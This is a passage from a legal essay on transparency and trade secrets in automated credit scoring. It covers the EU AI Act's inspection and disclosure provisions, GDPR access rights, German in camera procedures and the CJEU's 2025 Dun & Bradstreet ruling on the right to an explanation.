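Article 74 of the AI Act comes close to Martini's division. Paragraph 12 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or market them under their own name, to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. This can include remote access through a technical interface. Under paragraph 13, authorities can get the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and have exhausted the tests and checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

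Putting the data before the code suits learning systems, for the reason Martini gave in 2017. But the interface in paragraph 12 is for delivering documents and data sets, whereas Martini wanted permanent access to the system the operator actually uses. A bank's version, for example, may differ from the one the provider documented. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events and operators to keep the logs for at least six months, but it does not reverse the burden of proof if the logs are missing.

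Article 77 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation of high-risk systems. If the documentation does not show whether someone has broken the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test, and the authority must do so within a reasonable time. This resembles Martini's right to compel a test, but only public bodies have it. A private consumer association can complain to the authority under Article 85, but it cannot force a test.

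The Act gives the public less information than Martini proposed. Providers must register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III in an EU database, with a short description of their purpose and operating logic. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control are not public. Public authorities that use a registered system must add a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. A private bank that uses credit scoring must also carry out such an assessment and report the results to the authority, but it does not have to publish them. Martini's register would have given the public more information about credit scoring, the example he uses most often.

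Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The public therefore gets some information about training data, which Martini would leave to supervisors. The summary mainly helps people such as copyright holders find out whether a provider may have used their work. A rejected borrower learns nothing from it about the customers whose data a bank used to train its scoring model.

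In December 2026, only the last of these duties has much practical effect:

| Provision | Who can see what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(d) | The public: a summary of training content | Applies since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 49 and 71 | The public: database entries on high-risk systems | Uncertain for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 |
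| Article 74(12) and (13) | Market surveillance authorities: data sets and, as a last resort, source code | Uncertain for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 |
| Article 77 | Bodies protecting fundamental rights: documentation and official tests | Uncertain for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 |

The uncertainty has the same cause as with Article 86, namely the postponed classification of Annex III systems as high-risk.

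Germany's lead market surveillance authority is the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), according to Compliance Kit's *Market Surveillance (EU AI Act)*, a guide from a compliance consultancy. The European Commission's *Article 74* summary explains that the Act assigns different types of high-risk system to different authorities. Financial supervisors, for instance, are generally responsible for systems that banks use in their regulated business. The Act also provides for EU testing support structures that advise national authorities. This arrangement is closer to Martini's specialist authorities with a shared support unit than to a single algorithm authority.

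Until the high-risk rules apply, anyone who suspects that a credit score is unlawful can turn to a data protection authority. Article 58 of the GDPR already gives the authority access to all the personal data and information it needs for its tasks, but does not oblige a credit agency to maintain a permanent test interface.

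## How can trade secrets be protected without blocking scrutiny?

A data protection authority can demand a credit agency's scoring formula. A rejected borrower who asks for the same formula will probably be told that it is a trade secret. Martini accepts that the agency can withhold the formula from the borrower for this reason, but not from an authority or a court.

### What protects a scoring formula

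Trade secret law gives operators their main protection. Under the EU's Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if people in the relevant trade do not generally know it or have ready access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula usually meets these conditions. An agency that has spent years learning which data predict default would lose its advantage if a competitor could copy the result. Germany's Trade Secrets Act also requires a legitimate interest in secrecy, and a company would struggle to show one for a rule that unlawfully discriminates.

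Copyright protects less, because it covers the program code as a piece of writing but not the ideas behind it. A competitor may not copy the code, but copyright does not prevent a bank from telling an applicant that a missed payment lowered her score.

Operators can also invoke their basic rights to property and freedom of occupation. The state can restrict both rights for good reasons, so the operator's interest has to be weighed against the borrower's and does not automatically override it.

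The GDPR deals with the conflict in two places. Under Article 15(4), a person's right to a copy of her data must not adversely affect the rights of others. Recital 63 applies the same limit to the right of access as a whole, and mentions trade secrets and software copyright. Martini cites both as limits on what people can learn. But the recital also states that these considerations should not lead to a refusal of all information, a sentence he leaves out when he sets out the limits.

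### What SCHUFA had to reveal in 2014

On 28 January 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in favour of secrecy in case VI ZR 156/13, rejecting a woman's claim to know more about how SCHUFA calculated her score. She had at first failed to get finance for a car because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information about her, according to a press release from Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2014).

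Under the data protection statute then in force, she could learn which data SCHUFA held about her, which of them it used for the score, and what scores it had calculated, but not how much weight each item carried or which comparison groups SCHUFA had used. The court treated the weights and comparison groups as parts of the score formula, which the legislature had meant to protect. If the details became known, competitors could adopt the method, and it would lose its value.

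This was enough to correct a false entry like the one that had caused the claimant's trouble. It was of little use to someone whose data were correct but whose score was unfair, because she could not tell whether her address had lowered her score by one point or fifty.

Martini's "digital package leaflet" should name comparison groups and parameters without exposing trade secrets. But if the 2014 ruling determines what counts as a secret, the bank could leave comparison groups out of the leaflet. Martini's main example of what must stay hidden is source code, which suggests that he has a narrower idea of secrecy. He does not say where trade secrecy ends, however, and his leaflet needs a rule that a bank must describe the comparison group at least in general terms.

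### Confidential inspection

For Martini, the answer depends mainly on who receives the information. In a footnote to his opinion, he explains that secrecy no longer limits the duty to explain if there are adequate safeguards, such as confidential review by an authority.

As protection for the company, Martini cites section 30 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids authorities to reveal business secrets without authorisation. He also recommends in camera procedures, which keep the material from the other party. He models these on section 99 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure.

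Suppose an applicant sues a supervisory authority because it refused to act against a credit agency, and the authority's file contains the agency's formula. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The court asks for the file. The authority normally has to produce it, but the highest authority responsible, often a ministry, can refuse if the material must remain secret.
2. The applicant asks for a review of this refusal. The court passes her request to a specialised panel at a higher administrative court or the Federal Administrative Court.
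3. The panel orders the authority to submit the secret material and reads it. The applicant and her lawyer may not see it.
4. The panel decides, without a hearing, whether the refusal was lawful. Its written reasons must not reveal what the material contains.
5. If the refusal was unlawful, the authority has to produce the file and the applicant can read it. If it was lawful, the formula stays secret and the original court decides the case without it.

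Section 99 is an imperfect model for Martini's purpose. The panel decides whether the authority must disclose the formula, not whether the formula is fair. If the panel upholds the refusal, the judges deciding the applicant's case do not see the formula either. Martini needs a procedure in which someone uses the secret material to decide whether the scoring was lawful. A supervisor can do this in its own investigation, but the legislature would have to go beyond section 99 to let a court do it. Section 99 also covers only files held by public authorities, so it does not help an applicant who sues her bank in a civil court.

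### Can people contest what they may not see?

If a court did base its decision on a secret formula, the applicant could not respond to the most important evidence. Judges and officials may also miss things that she would notice. Suppose the formula deducts points for every change of address. A judge may find this reasonable, but an applicant who is a nurse and has moved three times for better jobs could explain why it is misleading in her case. She has no reason to mention the moves if she does not know that they counted against her.

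One reply is that without a confidential procedure, the company would fight every request for the formula, and perhaps nobody outside it would ever check the calculation. This is a good reason to have confidential inspection, but it does not justify leaving the applicant without an explanation. She can still receive one in plain language, and the court can compare it with the formula. The nurse would then learn that her moves had lowered her score, but not the exact calculation. The comparison would also address a weakness in Martini's duty to explain, which sets no standard of accuracy.

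Another solution is to let a few people on the borrower's side see the secret. Under Directive 2016/943, courts hearing lawsuits over stolen or misused trade secrets can already restrict access to documents and hearings, but at least one natural person from each party and the parties' lawyers must have access. Everyone involved has to keep the secret, even after the case ends. Since April 2025, section 273a of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure has allowed civil courts to use similar protections in other disputes. This suits a dispute between a borrower and a bank better than section 99 does, because the borrower does not compete with the bank and her lawyer can hire an expert. But the risk of a leak grows with the number of cases, so it would be sensible to reserve such access for disputes in which the plain explanation is not enough.

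Inspectors also need some secrecy. In slides from 2019, the Algorithm Accountability Lab, a research group in Kaiserslautern, advises that the provider must not be able to tell which queries are tests, since it could then make its system treat them more favourably. The official test interface that Martini proposes would have to disguise the supervisor's invented applicants among the real ones, a requirement he does not mention.

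### Less secrecy, or more?

The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, made a more radical proposal in its 2018 report. Martini summarises it as a call for companies to waive trade secret protection for algorithmic systems so that outsiders can examine them effectively, but the report addressed its recommendation only to companies that supply systems to government.

That limit makes the proposal much stronger. A public authority has to justify its decisions to citizens, and it should not be able to avoid this by buying software from a company that keeps the reasons secret. The authority can also make the waiver a condition of the contract, so a supplier that doesn't want to disclose its secrets can decline. A private bank doesn't have the same duty to the public, and forcing it to give up a formula it has already developed would be a greater intrusion. For software that decides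 on benefits or university places, Martini's own reasoning supports a waiver, at least in favour of independent auditors. He already wants stricter advance checks for such systems.

There are two main arguments for more secrecy. The first is that companies will spend less on improving a scoring method if competitors can copy it for nothing. This argument applies mainly to the complete formula and the trained model, because a rival learns little from a letter telling one customer that an unpaid telephone bill lowered her score.

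The second argument is that people could use published code to manipulate the system. The Algorithm Accountability Lab gives this as one reason, along with economic ones, for regarding the publication of code as unhelpful and often harmful. The danger depends on what the system measures. If borrowers learn that paying bills on time improves their score and therefore pay on time, the lender is not harmed. If the score rewards something easy to fake, such as applying for a loan at a certain time of day, publication would make it less reliable, though such a criterion is a doubtful basis for refusing a loan anyway. The argument is strongest for fraud detection, where fraudsters could use a published list of warning signs to avoid being caught.

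German legal scholars have also looked for solutions between these positions. Ruth Janal's chapter in Rostalski's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), a collection produced with the federal consumer protection ministry, treats secrecy and transparency as "lines of conflict". Andrea Linhart is more optimistic in her Berlin dissertation, *Information aus der Blackbox* (2023). She writes of a "symbiosis" between explainability and secrecy, and works towards a system of graded transparency that distinguishes between public and private recipients.

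Linhart examines four ways of representing what a neural network has learned:

- machine code,
- source code together with the network's weights,
- descriptions, graphs and formulas, and
- the output of explanation methods, such as a statement of what would have changed the result.

For each, she asks what the law requires operators to disclose and how far trade secret law protects it. This is a useful addition to Martini's scheme, which is mostly about who should see a secret. The form of the information also matters. An applicant may learn more from being told "with one fewer unpaid bill you would have received the loan" than from a file of several million weights, and the bank reveals far less.

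### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The leading decision is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2025 on both explanations and trade secrets. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

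Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret freed it from telling her more. It had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough to explain her score, and that the agency had at least failed to justify withholding more. The decision became final, but the agency supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected CK's application because it thought the agency had met its obligation. CK took the city to court.

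The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive:

- the personal data used,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value given to her for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The court had reason to want such a check, because the information sent to CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the profile actually used had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

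On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that a person subject to a fully automated decision has a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. However complex the system is, the operator must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. The agency also had to explain why the favourable result it had shown her differed from the one actually used.

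The CJEU held that an operator cannot decide for itself whether to withhold information as a trade secret. If it believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must submit it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see. National legislatures may not fix the result of this balancing in advance, so the judgment also ruled out section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act, which generally excluded access if it would endanger a business or trade secret.

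### How far does the court agree with Martini?

The judgment supports Martini's basic arrangement, in which the affected person receives reasons and an authority or court carries out the inspection. Like Martini, the court did not think a formula would enlighten the average applicant.

The CJEU's judgment departs from Martini's view that the GDPR contains no general explanation duty. He read recital 71 as entitling people only to an answer to their objections, but the court used it to support a right to an explanation under Article 15. It reasoned that people need to understand a decision before they can comment on it or contest it. This order is more convincing, because CK could hardly have responded sensibly to a result whose basis she did not know. Martini remains right about assistance systems, because the judgment concerns only fully automated decisions within the meaning of Article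 22, including scores on which someone else decisively relies.

The CJEU also supported broader access to profiles than Martini did. It said that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile the agency had prepared for the phone company, if the agency had withheld it.

In Martini's scheme, the authority normally keeps a trade secret from the applicant, but under the judgment it can decide that she should see some or even all of the disputed information. Companies can therefore no longer assume that the weights and comparison groups protected in 2014 will stay secret in every case. The explanation the court suggested also reveals a little about the weights. If CK learns that a different address would have changed the result, she knows that the address mattered, though a competitor could not rebuild the formula from a single answer of this kind.

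A remaining weakness is that an operator has to submit material only when it claims secrecy, so one that gives a simple, plausible but false explanation can avoid submitting any. CK became suspicious because the refusal did not fit a good score. Someone who receives a bad score with the wrong reasons has no such warning, and the court did not adopt the expert's list of information for checking the explanation. That person can complain to the data protection authority, but the authority would need to test the explanation against the system without waiting for the operator to claim secrecy.

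### After the judgment

In a circular of 11 March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) quickly alerted the trade association for financial service providers to the judgment and reminded it of the special right to information about credit scoring.

The procedure is less clear. Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts questions about when and how operators should submit their secrets, and more work for supervisors. That could be a lot of work if an agency resubmitted its formula for each of thousands of customers. A sensible authority would examine the formula once and then consider what each applicant needs to know, which would still respect the court's demand for a decision in each case.

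German practice did not change immediately. The judgment LG Bayreuth (2025), delivered by a Bavarian regional court on 29 April, describes a credit agency that withheld its algorithms and weights even from people who made a request under the GDPR. The description refers to the 2014 SCHUFA ruling as the case law "so far". Because that ruling interpreted a national statute that no longer applies, it is a poor basis for refusing such requests automatically. Where a score was decisive, the agency can still argue that its weights should remain secret, but it must make that argument to an authority or court and show what it wants to protect.

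Article 78 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities and others involved in enforcing the Act to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, must secure them against cyberattacks, and must delete them when they no longer need them. As Martini proposed, the company receives protection in return for giving the authority access, and the article gives it no general right to refuse an inspection because the material is secret. But Article 78 does not regulate how much of the authority's findings a rejected borrower may read. If her score was decisive, she can rely on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to have an authority weigh the company's secrecy against her need for an explanation. She has no comparable right under the GDPR if the score was only one factor among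 several.
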